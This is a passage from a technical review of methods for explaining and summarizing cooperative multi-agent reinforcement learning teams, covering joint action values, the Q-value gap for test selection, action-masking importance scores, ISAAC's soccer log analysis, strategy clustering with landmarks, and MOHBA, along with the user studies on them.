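Suppose a model minimizes squared error in state A, with equal weight on all four joint actions. The best increasing function assigns 10 to lifting together and 1.33 to everything else. This shrinks the joint range from 10 to 8.67 and the interaction term from 14 to 8.67. It also removes the 4-point value of the fallback, so the values no longer show that a lone lift is worse than no lift. The best sum fits worse, with values of 6.5 for lifting together, 3.5 for each lone lift and 0.5 for no lift. Its range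 is 6 and its interaction term is zero. Lifting together still has the highest value under both models, so a team can act correctly even when its action values are inaccurate.

An additive model gives an interaction term of zero in every state. In one state of a small game in the QMIX paper, two agents earned 8 if both chose action B, 1 if only one did, and 0 if neither did, so the true interaction term was 6. After 5,000 episodes of random play, QMIX had learned the four values exactly. VDN, which is additive, had learned 6.51, 2.31, 2.33 and −1.87, giving an interaction term of zero. So QMIX can represent agents strengthening the effect of each other's actions, but not one agent's choice reversing which action is better for another.

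*Coordination graphs* relax this limit by adding a value table for each pair of agents. The individual values cancel out of the interaction term, leaving only the pair's table. Ten agents with five actions each require 45 tables of 25 entries, or 1,125 numbers per state.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, used these tables to score how much each pair of agents needs to coordinate in a given state. For each action of agent i, they measured how much the pair's value varies with agent j's action, and they took the largest variance as the score. To reduce communication within the team, they kept only the highest-scoring pairs. In a game where 15 sensors track three wandering targets, they kept 10% of the pairs, and in a sample state all of those pairs involved sensors near a target. This suggests that pair scores could also be used to show a viewer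 which agents to watch.

The variance score depends on how the model divides value between individuals and pairs. If the model put all of state C's value into the pair's table, C would score 25 in one direction, the same as A. Wang and colleagues penalize large variances in the pair tables during training. The interaction term does not depend on how the value is divided, because individual effects cancel.

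Both scores depend on the accuracy of the tables, which are hard to learn. An agent pair tries just one of its 25 action combinations at each step, so many entries go without updates for long stretches. Wang and colleagues found that training in one StarCraft battle diverged until they let similar actions share information. They also tested an earlier coordination-graph method on the sensor game and found that removing its pair tables did not change performance. The individual values alone determined the team's actions, so a high pair score from that model would not have explained what the team did.

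The idea that agents need to coordinate only in some states is much older than these networks. In *Sparse Cooperative Q-learning*, Kok and Vlassis let agents learn joint values only in states that a designer had listed in advance. In *Utile coordination*, Kok, 't Hoen and colleagues (2005) started with agents that learned separately and added dependencies between them where statistics on their returns justified it. Both methods aimed to make learning more efficient, but a list of states where coordination helps is also a good starting point for a summary.

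### More realistic comparisons than the worst joint action

Amir and Amir acknowledged a weakness in their score: it depends on actions the agent would never take. This weakness is more serious for a team, because the worst joint action may require every agent to choose badly at the same time. If each agent independently takes its worst action 10% of the time, two agents do so together in 1% of steps, but ten agents do so together once in ten billion steps.

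Estimation errors also widen the joint range as the team grows. With errors of the size assumed earlier, the expected range among equally good joint actions rises from 3.9 for two agents to more than 10 for ten agents.

One remedy is to let a single agent deviate at a time while its teammates keep the actions they took. For ten agents with five actions each, this needs only 41 values. If both robots lift in state A, their ranges are 10 and 10, compared with 5 and 5 in state B and 10 and 0 in state C. But if both robots stand still in state A, each has a range of 4, and either one would make things worse by lifting alone. The score doesn't show that they could gain 6 points by lifting together. Single deviations can therefore show why successful coordination matters, but they miss chances to coordinate that the team doesn't take. Letting pairs deviate would reveal the missed chance here, but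 would require the 761 values above.

Another score compares an agent's action with its usual behavior instead of its worst action. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) describes how COMA, a training method for cooperative teams, takes the value of the team's joint action and subtracts the value expected if one agent drew its action from its policy while the others' actions stayed the same. If both robots lift in state A, agent 1's score is 10 − 9 = 1. If agent 1 fails to lift while its partner does, the score is 0 − 9 = −9. This score helps find slips, but it is close to zero for a vital decision in which the agent acts as usual.

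The variance can also weight each combination of actions by how likely the team is to choose it. With the 90% probabilities from the example instead of equal weights, the variance is 14.9 in state A, 4.5 in B and 9 in C, so the joint lift now ranks first. The worst combinations have little effect because they are rare. If a team never varies its actions, every state has a variance of zero, so this version fails unless someone assumes a plausible error rate.

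*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does not use action values. It defines an agent's importance as the change in the team's reward when that agent acts randomly. Trying every combination would take too long, so the method trains a second set of agents, one for each team member, to decide at every step whether to replace that member's action with a random one. These "masking agents" are rewarded for each action they randomize and penalized if the team's total reward changes. A member whose action they rarely randomize counts as important. Because the masking agents learn together, the method can account for dependencies between team members.

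Chen and colleagues checked the scores by randomizing the action of the top-ranked agent at each step and measuring how much the reward changed. Across seven tasks, their method did 11% to 118% better than three alternatives, including one based on the value each agent learns in methods like QMIX. In the largest task, a battle with 27 agents, the alternatives did about as well as picking agents at random, or worse. They suggest that values learned to guide behavior explain it only as a byproduct. However, their test compared agents within a moment, and a score that does this poorly can still be good at choosing moments.

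In *MAGIC-MASK*, Maliha and Hougen (2025) apply randomization to states and call the result "jointly critical states". Randomizing actions at the steps their method selected reduced reward by 15% to 16% in four games, compared with 10% to 15% for other methods. But the procedure randomizes each agent's actions separately, often in its own copy of the game, then pools the states found for each agent. It never compares combinations of actions, so it has no obvious way to distinguish state A from state C.

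### Evidence from people

No published study appears to have selected joint states by the joint range, a combination of separate ranges or the interaction term and then tested the resulting summaries on people. The Pac-Man experiments with HIGHLIGHTS used one agent, so they don't show which of these scores would help a viewer understand a team.

Chen and colleagues came closest. They marked the agents that each method rated most important in replays and showed the replays to 36 people, 75% of whom thought the new method's marks fit their intuition better and 58% of whom found them helpful for spotting flaws in the team's strategy. But these are opinions about which agents to watch, and the study did not measure whether people could predict the team's behavior or identify which agents depended on which.

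Other user studies have tested different kinds of team explanation. Boggess and colleagues showed 20 people summaries built from the order in which agents complete tasks. In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) had 31 people assess explanations based on sequences of the agents' actions, and reported that participants found them clear and useful. Neither result shows whether a viewer would learn more from five clips chosen for the largest joint ranges or for the largest interaction terms.

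## Other signals that a joint moment matters

Agents that share a reward should roughly agree on how much of it is still to come. If one agent's action values predict 100 points and its partner's predict 20, something may be wrong, even if the joint range in that state is small. Gross and colleagues use such disagreements to find situations where a team is likely to fail. Other researchers have looked for important moments without using action values, by randomizing the agents' actions or by searching match logs for what came before a goal.

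### The Q-value gap

Suppose each agent i has its own action values Qᵢ, which depend on its own observation oᵢ. The highest of these values is the agent's prediction of the team's return. Gross and colleagues add up the differences between these predictions over every pair of agents:

D(s) = Σ_{i<j} | maxₐ Qᵢ(oᵢ, a) − maxₐ Qⱼ(oⱼ, a) |

A state has a *Q-value gap* if D(s) exceeds a threshold λ. If two agents predict 100 and 20, D is 80. If a third agent also predicts 100, D rises to 160, because the prediction of 20 now differs by 80 from each of two others.

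Since D depends on the size of the team and the scale of its rewards, each team needs its own threshold. Gross and colleagues run 25 episodes, compute D at the start of each, and set λ at the 90th percentile, so that about one starting state in ten should have a gap (D above λ). This estimate is rough. When they repeated the calibration many times, the share of starts above the threshold mostly fell between 4% and 25%. A stricter threshold, meant to select 1% of starts, selected from 0.4% to 12%.

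DisQ (for "disagreeing Q-values") selects test cases. It takes possible starting states from a generator and runs the team only from those where the agents' Q-values disagree. Checking a state takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation, which saves time because test runs are slow.

The gap does not measure how much coordination matters. The three example states from the previous section show this when the robots choose the better action 90% of the time. Both robots have a best value of 9 in the joint lift and 9.5 with separate pickups, so D is 0 in both states. Their best values differ only in the state that depends on agent 1 alone, where they are 10 and 9. A summary based on D would therefore never include the joint lift, the only state in which the actions have to match.

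The method also needs agents that have each learned to estimate the team's return, so it doesn't suit VDN or QMIX, where an agent's own value is only one input to the team's value. Gross and colleagues rule out policies that output only action probabilities, and the common design in which all the agents share one critic, because the method relies on differences between estimates and a single critic provides only one.

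### Failure rates with and without the gap

Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four environments. In Simple Spread, two to six agents have to cover landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, an agent that cannot move tells a second agent which landmark to visit. In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins on a grid. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight. The researchers trained each team in two ways, with a single network shared by all the agents and with a separate network for each agent.

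They compared random starting states with a genetic search, which creates new starts by combining and altering the two that earned the lowest rewards. They ran each search with and without the gap as a filter. They gave every method 1,000 episodes and repeated this 25 times. A run counted as a failure if its reward was as low as the worst 5% of runs from random starts. Because of ties, more than 5% of runs from random starts failed in some environments. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed in six of the 16 combinations of environment, team size and training.

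| Environment (agents), networks | Random | Random + gap | Genetic | Genetic + gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener (2), separate | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Speaker Listener (2), shared | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| Simple Spread (2), separate | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Simple Spread (3), shared | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Coin Collector (2), shared | 8.6 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 25.0 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies (2), separate | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

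Adding the gap to random testing raised the failure rate in 12 of the 16 combinations, significantly in ten of them. Adding it to genetic search raised the rate in only eight, so the evidence that the gap helps is much stronger for random testing than for a search that already looks for low rewards. Genetic search with the gap still needed far fewer runs than random testing. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, it found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000.

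Runs count as failures here because their rewards are low, which doesn't necessarily mean the agents failed to coordinate. To see how often the two coincide, Gross and colleagues counted collisions in Simple Spread with two agents. With separate networks, agents collided in 48% of the failed runs and 22% of the others. In Speaker Listener, the listener finished nearest the wrong landmark in about 99% of the failed runs, but also in 64% of the others.

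The gap is useful only under certain conditions:

- **The agents need enough training.** In Simple Spread with a shared network, a team trained for 10 million steps failed less often from starts with a gap than from random ones (2.7% against 5.0%). After 100 million steps, it failed more often (7.7%).
- **The start has to matter.** The agents' initial positions account for 7% of the variation in reward in two-agent Simple Spread but only 0.4% in Knight Wizard Zombies, where the gap made no difference.
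- **The agents have to disagree.** In Knight Wizard Zombies, 85% of failures with a shared network and 63% with separate networks never showed a gap at any step.

The last condition matters because agents can be wrong together. In one Simple Spread run, both agents' values predicted a return of about −40, but the team's reward was −83. The two predictions differed by 4.5, just above the threshold of 3.79, while the error they shared was almost ten times as large.

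### When agents are right to disagree

Agents with different observations should sometimes make different predictions. Suppose rescuing a victim is worth 100 points and the team always rescues a victim who is nearby. The aerial robot has detected a nearby victim, so it should predict 100 points. If the ground robot's observations leave a 20% chance that a victim is nearby, it should predict 20. The predictions differ by 80 points, even though each is right given that robot's observations.

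Such a moment may still deserve a clip, because it shows one robot with information that its teammate lacks. A viewer could watch whether the information reaches the teammate. But labeling the clip a coordination failure would be misleading.

When the agents share a network, identical inputs produce identical values, so every gap comes from a difference in what the agents observe (or in how the environment presents it to them). The gap can still pick out bad starts. In Speaker Listener, the speaker observes the target but not the distances to the landmarks, while the listener observes the distances but not the target. If all the landmarks are far away, only the listener's values can reflect the long trip. Some of the strong results in this environment may therefore come from difficult starts instead of misunderstandings.

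Agents with identical observations can still disagree about a state's value. In the state where only agent 1's action matters, agent 1's best value is 10 and agent 2's is 9. Both are accurate, because agent 1's value is calculated for agent 1 acting correctly and agent 2's includes agent 1's mistakes.

### Using the gap in a summary

DisQ checks only the starting state, but a summary needs moments from the whole episode. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, 22% of failed runs had a gap at the start and another 59% developed one later. Checking only the start saves no simulation when the episodes are already recorded, so someone summarizing them could compute D at every step.

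In the same environment, however, D exceeded the threshold at some point in 38% of the runs that did not fail, compared with 82% of those that did. Since failures are rare, only about 12% of the runs with a gap would be failures, roughly twice the rate among all runs. With a shared network, gaps were about as common in successful runs as in failed ones, so checking every step would not help.

Gross and colleagues present the gap between the two predictions as a simple explanation of why a test failed, but they did not show it to viewers. Nobody knows whether clips chosen this way help people predict a team's behavior or spot its mistakes. Viewers can't see the predictions in a recording, so each clip would probably need a caption with both numbers.

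### Randomizing actions: MAGIC-MASK

Another way to find important moments is to disturb the agents' actions and measure how much harm this does. *StateMask*, a single-agent method from 2023, trains a mask network much like the masking agents in the previous section. The mask makes the agent act randomly wherever this does little harm, and the remaining steps count as important. *RICE* (2024) scores each state by the probability that its mask leaves the agent's action unchanged.

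MAGIC-MASK, by Maliha and Hougen, gives every agent its own mask:

1. At each step, an agent's mask outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.5, the agent follows its policy. Otherwise it takes a random action.
2. After a round of play, the training procedure updates the policies and the masks.
3. The agents pool the states that they have already tested, so that each can concentrate on states its peers haven't tried.

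The policies and masks learn together, so the method affects the training of the team it explains. To summarize a team that is already trained, someone would need to adapt the procedure.

The paper is inconsistent about which states count as critical. By the logic of *StateMask*, they should be the states with mask values above 0.5, and an appendix uses that definition. The main algorithm instead labels the states at or below 0.5 as critical and shares those. Anyone who implements it as written could show viewers the least important moments.

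The basic training target pushes the average mask value toward 0.5, so a mask that output exactly 0.5 in every state would meet it perfectly while randomizing every action. The procedure relies on an added term for preserving reward to separate important states from unimportant ones.

Maliha and Hougen judge each method by how much reward falls when the agents act randomly at the steps it selects. They used the four games covered in the previous section and a football task in which three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. In the football task, reward fell by 3.25 when the agents acted randomly at the steps MAGIC-MASK selected, and by 2.00 at those selected by the method of Chen and colleagues. The paper's text describes MAGIC-MASK's losses as the smallest, but they are the largest, and a larger loss is a better result on this measure.

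MAGIC-MASK's advantage depends on the threshold. In Connect 4, disturbing the steps it selected lowered the reward by 16.2% at a threshold of 0.5, but by 12.9% at 0.4 and 12.1% at 0.6. The figure for the best competing method was 14.9%. Each competing method also has exactly the same score in all four games for how far the disturbance shifts the policy. Games as different as Pong and a card game would rarely produce identical scores, so the results need replication.

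Maliha and Hougen did not test the method with people. They plan user studies that would compare its output with human judgment and, for driving, with hazards that people have marked.

Separate masks can also miss moments when teammates could cover for each other. Suppose either of two robots can put out a fire. Randomizing one robot's actions doesn't reduce the reward if the other puts the fire out, so both masks may mark the moment as unimportant. But if both robots act randomly, the fire may keep burning. The masks of Chen and colleagues learn in the same environment and lose reward when the fire keeps burning, which encourages them not to randomize both robots at once.

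In a StarCraft battle of 27 units against 30, those masks marked units on the flanks that spread out to surround the enemy, a maneuver that a viewer watching who hits whom might overlook. Chen and colleagues also tried to improve play by replacing the top-ranked agent's action with one from a similar situation in a high-reward episode. In a football counterattack, this raised the average reward by 1.44, compared with at most 0.07 when other methods chose which agent's action to replace. This gain is better evidence that the marked agents matter than a drop in reward from random actions alone.

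Disturbances other than random actions can also be useful. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) trains an adversary to find a small change to an agent's action that is likely to turn success into failure. If a robot can grip a part in many ways but drops it when its hand is slightly too far left, random actions might rarely expose the danger, but the adversary would search for it. Extending this to a team would require an adversary that can change several agents' actions at once.

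Single-agent research also suggests that decisive moments are rare. *CARL* (2025) resampled the actions of a language-model search agent in 294 states. This had almost no effect on the result in more than half of the states, but the result varied widely in about 10%. If the same is true of teams, a short summary could include a large share of their decisive moments, but resampling one agent's action would not show which teammates have to act together.

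### ISAAC: finding patterns in match logs

Researchers were selecting moments from team recordings long before these methods existed. *Automated Assistants for Analyzing Team Behaviors* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, around 2000) describes ISAAC, a program that analyzed simulated soccer matches from the RoboCup competition. Each team had 11 agents and no central controller. ISAAC used only logs of what happened on the field, so it could analyze any team without its code or action values, but an analyst had to specify what mattered in the game.

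**Key events.** In ISAAC's first level of analysis, the analyst chose the critical events and the features that described them. In soccer, the events were shots on goal, with eight features such as the speed of the ball, the aim of the shot and the distance to the nearest defender. A decision-tree program then learned rules that separated goals from misses, and ISAAC played back the shots that matched each rule. The analyst could also adjust the penalty for misclassifying a goal, which mattered because goals were rare. An early analysis of one team misclassified 18 of its 68 goals but only 3 of its 306 misses.

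ISAAC then reversed one condition of a rule at a time. For example, a team called Andhill had missed all 66 of its shots that were both slow and aimed far from the center of the goal. Among fast shots with the same poor aim, it scored 2 and missed 7. Among slow shots aimed closer to the center, it scored 51 and missed 96. Nair and colleagues concluded that Andhill should work on its aim, and the team's developer was surprised by how poor its shooting was. The difference in success rates (22% against 35%) is less persuasive than the totals, since the 22% comes from only nine shots. It is also a correlation, and a player may aim toward the center only when the goalkeeper has left it open.

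**Patterns of interaction.** The second level covered the sequence of kicks before a goal. The analyst decided how to label each kick and how many kicks to include. Nair and colleagues labeled each kick by whether it came from the eventual scorer, a teammate or an opponent. They used the last three kicks, which gave an average of 6.6 patterns per team. Using the last five raised the average to almost 17, with as many as 29 for one team, which is too many for a person to take in easily.

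ISAAC counted how often each pattern led to a goal and searched for "near misses", sequences that closely resembled a successful pattern but differed at the last step and failed. One team, Windmill Wanderer, scored 17 of its 37 goals by having one player dribble and shoot, but it also had 27 near misses with this pattern. When a teammate controlled the ball before passing to the scorer, the team had 9 goals and 4 near misses. So the team's most common way of scoring also seemed to be one of its less reliable ones, which a clip of a goal would not show.

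The same analysis could reveal a change in how a team coordinates. Nair and colleagues compared two sets of simulated evacuations in which 11 agents, including eight helicopter pilots, exchanged about 1,000 messages per run. They didn't expect much difference, but ISAAC found that the patterns had changed significantly. The helicopters explicitly synchronized before landing in the older runs but not in the newer ones. The analyst had to decide which message details to ignore and how to treat repeated messages.

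**Whole-game trends.** One game contains many shots but only one final score, so ISAAC's third level pooled games from many teams. The analyst supplied 12 statistics, such as possession time and the average position of the last defender, and divided the results into seven classes from a big loss to a big win. ISAAC learned rules that linked the statistics to the results. For each new game, it found the best-fitting rule and turned it into a short text report with links to clips, using templates that people had to write by hand.

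On unseen games, the rules gave the correct class 39% of the time and a close one another 33%. At the 1999 competition, 75% of the 20 people surveyed rated the reports "very good". However, they had just watched the games, and the survey didn't test whether they learned anything from the reports about how the teams played.

### Showing failures or typical behavior

Clips chosen to show failures make a team look less reliable than it is. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, 5% of runs from random starts failed, compared with 22.7% of the runs that genetic search and the gap selected. A viewer who took the selected runs as typical would think the team failed more than four times as often as it does. If a viewer watches five runs drawn at random from each group, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 23% for the random starts and 72% for the selected ones.

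Random runs have the opposite problem, because someone who watches five of them will probably see no failures. Even a representative sample of ordinary play can leave out moments when the team could have followed a different strategy.

ISAAC's patterns of interaction suggest one way to combine the two. A clip of Windmill Wanderer's dribbling next to a clip of a near miss, with the counts of 17 and 27, shows both what the team does and how often that works. But the counts cover only successful attacks and failed ones that resemble them, so the summary also needs frequencies from ordinary matches to show how often the team attacks.

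## Covering the different strategies a team can follow

Suppose the rescue team of three completes 100 recorded missions. Ground robot 1 fights the fire in 80 of them, ground robot 2 in 15, and the aerial robot in 5. The team loses 20 points when a ground robot makes a mistake near the flames and 50 when the aerial robot does, because the aerial robot is easier to damage. The states with the largest joint range then all come from the five missions in which the aerial robot fights the fire. A summary of the top five moments would show the aerial robot at the fire every time, although it rarely goes there.

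Choosing moments by importance score can leave out a strategy, because the scores compare the actions available in one state and ignore how often the team reaches that kind of state. A rule against near-duplicates doesn't reliably help, because it compares individual states rather than whole runs. Moments from the same strategy can look quite different, and two different strategies can have identical opening moments. It is safer to group whole runs by strategy and then choose moments from each group.

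### Clustering the runs

*Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pandya, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows people who are about to work with robots the different strategies a team can follow. One of its two tasks is a maze from *Co-GAIL* (Wang, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2021). Two players each have to fetch a jewel from behind a door and carry it to an exit. A door stays open only while someone stands on its button, so one player holds it open while the other goes in. Neither player can collect both jewels, so the players then swap roles. They can start with either jewel, and either player can fetch it, which makes four strategies.

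The method starts with a set of recorded runs and a *strategy vector* for each, which is a list of numbers representing how the team played. For the maze, the vectors came from Co-GAIL, a model that learned from pairs of people playing together. In the other task, three agents must reach their goals without colliding. Pandya and colleagues ran a game solver from 500 slightly different starting positions and used the resulting control policies as the vectors. They note that in some tasks the recorded trajectory, written out as one long list, works well enough as the vector. However, comparing two such lists step by step can make the runs seem very different just because one team started a few steps late.

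Next, k-means clustering sorts the vectors into k groups. It starts with k provisional centers, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. Someone still has to choose k, and Pandya and colleagues used *silhouette analysis*, which measures how well each run fits its group. If a is a run's average distance to the other runs in its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the runs in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette value is

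s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A silhouette value near 1 means the run is well inside its cluster, a value near 0 means it is on the border between clusters, and a negative value suggests that it belongs in another cluster. For example, if four runs have the one-number vectors 0, 1, 10 and 11, splitting them into {0, 1} and {10, 11} gives an average silhouette of 0.90. The average drops to 0.45 with {0}, {1} and {10, 11}, because a run alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. Two clusters therefore fit these runs better than three. For the navigation task, the analysis favored three clusters.

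This procedure handles rare strategies poorly. The usual silhouette score averages over all runs, so large clusters dominate it, and Semoglou, Likas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Composite Silhouette*, warn that it can hide poor separation in small ones. If a cluster of 95 runs has a silhouette of 0.8 and a cluster of 5 has a silhouette of 0, the average over all runs is 0.76. Averaging within each cluster first gives 0.4. *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation* (2024) demonstrated the problem on synthetic data and recommended averaging by cluster when the data are unbalanced. But averaging by cluster can give too much weight to a few odd runs that aren't a real strategy. Semoglou and colleagues combine the two averages over many random subsamples, so that the choice of k doesn't depend on a single clustering.

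A rare strategy can also be lost before clustering. If its vectors look the same as those of other strategies, no choice of k can recover it. Wang and colleagues found that when one way of playing dominates the training data, the network that infers strategies tends to map uncommon behavior onto the common codes. They added a training term that penalizes the model when it can't reproduce a person's recorded actions from the inferred strategy. When trained on two deliberately unbalanced sets of maze recordings, this version recovered more of the two underrepresented strategies than the alternatives did.

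### Landmarks within a strategy

A cluster of 50 runs is still too much to watch. Pandya and colleagues reduce it to *landmarks*, which are states (or small groups of similar states) that every run in the cluster passes through.

The idea comes from *TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020), which summarized the policies of single agents. Its example is a digital assistant that plans a trip to a flight, with many contingencies for traffic and delays. Whatever happens, the traveler has to reach the station, the shuttle stop, the airport and the gate, in that order, before boarding. Some landmarks, such as reaching the gate, are necessary for anyone to complete the task. Others are specific to the policy. For example, being in a taxi is a landmark if this plan always uses one, even though other travelers might take the train.

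A team with several strategies has few landmarks of either kind. For example, "Player 1 holds the upper jewel while player 2 stands on the upper button" is true at some point in only half of the maze strategies. Sreedharan and colleagues allow landmarks joined by "or", which would cover both cases, but they prove that enough of these can describe an entire policy, so a summary that used them all would leave nothing out. Looking for landmarks within each cluster keeps them specific. In one maze strategy, for example, player 1 moves to the upper button while player 2 collects the upper jewel.

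Sreedharan and colleagues derive landmarks from a model of the environment, so they can guarantee that every possible run satisfies them. Pandya and colleagues have only recordings. They divide the state space into discrete cells and cluster the states within each strategy, setting the number of landmarks by hand. This finds places where the runs gather, but it doesn't require every run to pass through them. If it did, a single misplaced run that skipped a state would remove that landmark for the other 49.

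Landmarks also pick out different moments than importance scores do. A landmark can be a moment when little is at stake, and a near-disaster that happened in only one run will never be a landmark. Landmarks are more useful to a viewer who needs to know the plan than to one who is looking for faults.

In pilot studies, many users said some text would help. Pandya and colleagues therefore described the rules and the landmark positions in text and asked ChatGPT to describe, in fewer than 15 words, what happens between each landmark and the next.

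### The point where strategies separate

Landmarks show what happens within a strategy. A viewer also needs to see where the team commits to one. For this, Pandya and colleagues adapted the critical states of Huang and colleagues, which are states where a policy strongly prefers a few actions. A *strategy-critical state* is one where the preferred actions depend on the strategy:

(1/k²) Σᵢ Σⱼ D_KL( π(· | s, zᵢ) ‖ π(· | s, zⱼ) ) > t

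Here zᵢ is the center of strategy cluster i, π(· | s, zᵢ) gives the action probabilities in state s under that strategy, and t is a threshold. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) log [P(a)/Q(a)], is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

Suppose a player heads for the upper button with probability 0.9 and the lower one with probability 0.1 under one strategy, and the reverse under another. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 1.76 in each direction. Averaging over all four pairs, including each strategy paired with itself, gives a score of 0.88. A few steps earlier, when the player crosses the same open floor under both strategies, the score is zero.

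This is why the method tends to find the last state that the strategies share. Before that state, the team takes the same actions under each strategy, and after it, the team enters states that occur in only one of them. Pandya and colleagues report that most of the states they found show the two players just before committing to a strategy, and they use these states to set the first landmark of each explanation.

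The ordinary critical-states method would miss this moment. If a team picks each strategy half the time, its overall action probabilities at the fork are spread out, so the entropy is high and the method classifies the state as unimportant. The divergence is high because it compares the strategies separately.

The formula has two drawbacks for a team with many strategies. It needs the policy's action probabilities under every strategy, even in states that some strategies never reach, where those probabilities are unreliable. Searching only states that appear in runs from several clusters would be safer. Also, when a single strategy diverges from the rest, the average shrinks as the number of strategies grows. Pairs of that strategy with a different one make up 6 of the 16 ordered pairs when there are four strategies, but only 18 of 100 when there are ten. A threshold that detects a split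 between two common strategies can therefore miss the point where a rare one diverges.

### The study with people

Pandya and colleagues tested the explanations in person. They recruited 49 people and analyzed 43 in each task after excluding those who had technical problems. Each participant belonged to one of four groups:

- **Landmark images**, with the ChatGPT text.
- **Landmark videos**, which played a whole run but froze for ten seconds at each landmark to show the text.
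- **Plain videos** of a run from the center of the cluster.
- **No explanation.**

The groups were small, with 8 to 14 people per group in the maze task and 7 to 13 in the navigation task. Participants saw one strategy and played a game with the robot, then did the same for each remaining strategy. At the end, they played with a new robot that followed a random strategy without announcing it.

| Measure | Maze | Navigation |
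|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the first game | Landmark images and landmark videos beat no explanation; plain videos did not | All three formats beat no explanation |
| Following the suggested strategy | Landmark images beat plain videos | No difference |
| Number of strategies played | Landmark images and landmark videos beat no explanation | All three formats beat no explanation |
| How smooth the teamwork felt | No difference | All three formats beat no explanation |
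| Time to finish with the new robot | No difference | No difference |

The type of explanation accounted for 25% of the variation in first-game times in the maze and 67% in the navigation task. The 67% figure may be fragile because Pandya and colleagues removed outliers, and the degrees of freedom they report imply that the comparison used only 34 of the 43 times.

The evidence that explanations help is stronger than the evidence that landmarks in particular help. In the maze, landmarks beat no explanation and plain videos didn't, but this doesn't show that landmarks beat plain videos. The only significant difference between the two was that people followed the robot's suggestion more often after seeing landmark images than after seeing plain videos. Both landmark formats also included text, and the plain videos apparently did not, so the text may account for some of the benefit.

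The study's design partly determined the count of strategies. People without an explanation mostly repeated whichever strategy they had played first, while a robot proposed a new one to the others each time. Practice may also have hidden any benefit in the final game. By then everyone had played the same maze from the same start four times, which Pandya and colleagues suggest was enough to prepare them for any partner.

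The study also provides little evidence about whether landmarks describe a learned policy faithfully. In a pilot, the Co-GAIL robot completed one of the maze strategies with only 25% of participants. Pandya and colleagues replaced it with planners that move from one landmark to the next and infer from the person's movements which strategy they have chosen. The explanations matched the robot's behavior because the robot was following the landmarks.

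Most importantly for summaries, every participant was about to join the team. The study measured whether they could play well, and nobody had to watch a team from outside and identify its strategies, estimate how often it uses each one, or predict what it would do next. Someone who joins the team can also correct a misunderstanding by watching the robot react, but an operator reading a summary can't.

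### Learning joint and individual behavior together

Pandya and colleagues' method gives each run one label, but a viewer may also want to know which agents behave differently between two strategies. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) introduces MOHBA (Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer), which learns the team's strategies and each agent's behaviors together. It needs only recorded states and actions, not rewards, action values or access to the agents' networks.

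MOHBA describes each trajectory τ with a joint vector z_ω for the whole team and a local vector z_αⁱ for each agent i. One network reads the trajectory and proposes the joint vector, and another proposes the local ones. A third network then has to reproduce each agent's actions from the state and that agent's local vector alone. Training maximizes

Σ log πⁱ(aᵢ | s, z_αⁱ) − β [ Σᵢ D_KL( q(z_αⁱ | τ) ‖ p(z_αⁱ | z_ω) ) + D_KL( q(z_ω | τ) ‖ p(z_ω) ) ]

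averaged over the recordings, where the first sum runs over time steps and agents. It rewards accurate reproduction, so the local vectors have to contain whatever distinguishes one way of acting from another. The second sum penalizes local vectors that the joint vector could not have predicted, which ties the two levels together. The last term keeps the joint vectors close to a shared distribution p(z_ω), a mixture of several bell curves that encourages distinct clusters. The number β sets how much the penalties count.

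In the simplest test, three agents start at the center of a map and earn rewards for climbing any of three equally distant hills. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained 50 teams and recorded 25,000 trajectories at regular intervals during training. Two teams finished with similar rewards but went to different hills, which the reward curves don't show. In one joint cluster, all three agents climb the top-left hill. In another, agents 0 and 2 climb the bottom-left hill while agent 1 goes right. A third contains early runs in which the agents haven't settled on a hill. Each agent's local vectors form three main clusters, one per hill, and they show that agent 1 behaved the same way in both teams with similar rewards.

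Describing each agent's habits separately would shorten a summary. Three agents with three hills each could produce 27 combinations, but nine individual habits are enough to describe them. The summary still needs to cover joint strategies, because a team may use only some of the combinations. In a second game, two agents each enter region A or B, and they earn a reward unless both enter B. Two habits per agent would suggest four joint strategies, but MOHBA found the three that earn rewards. Someone who summarized the agents separately could easily pair two clips of agents entering B and show a plan that the team doesn't follow.

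Omidshafiei and colleagues compared MOHBA with a version that has no local level. In the hill game, MOHBA predicted actions much better (an error of 1.3 against 6.9), but its joint clusters were only slightly tighter. The average distance between a trajectory and its cluster's mean was 0.17 for MOHBA and 0.18 for the simpler version. The local level is therefore worth having if the viewer needs to see which agent does what, but the simpler model may be good enough for sorting whole runs.

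The method also worked on larger problems. In a simulated cheetah, one agent controls the back leg and another controls the front. MOHBA separated two ways of running that differ in how the front leg moves, while the back leg moves similarly in both. In a hide-and-seek game with two hiders and two seekers, Omidshafiei and colleagues mixed 400 trajectories from four stages of training, which OpenAI had labeled by hand with names such as "fort building" and "ramp defense". MOHBA's clusters corresponded well to those labels, although it had no access to them.

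However, these recordings come from many teams, or from one team at several stages of training, so most of the clusters separate different policies. In a summary of a single finished team, any variety has to come from that team's own recordings. If the team always climbs the same hills, there is only one strategy to show, even if other teams or earlier versions of this one found more. Omidshafiei and colleagues also judged the clusters by looking at plots and comparing labels, and did not test whether the clusters help anyone else understand a team.

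### Newer ways of finding strategies

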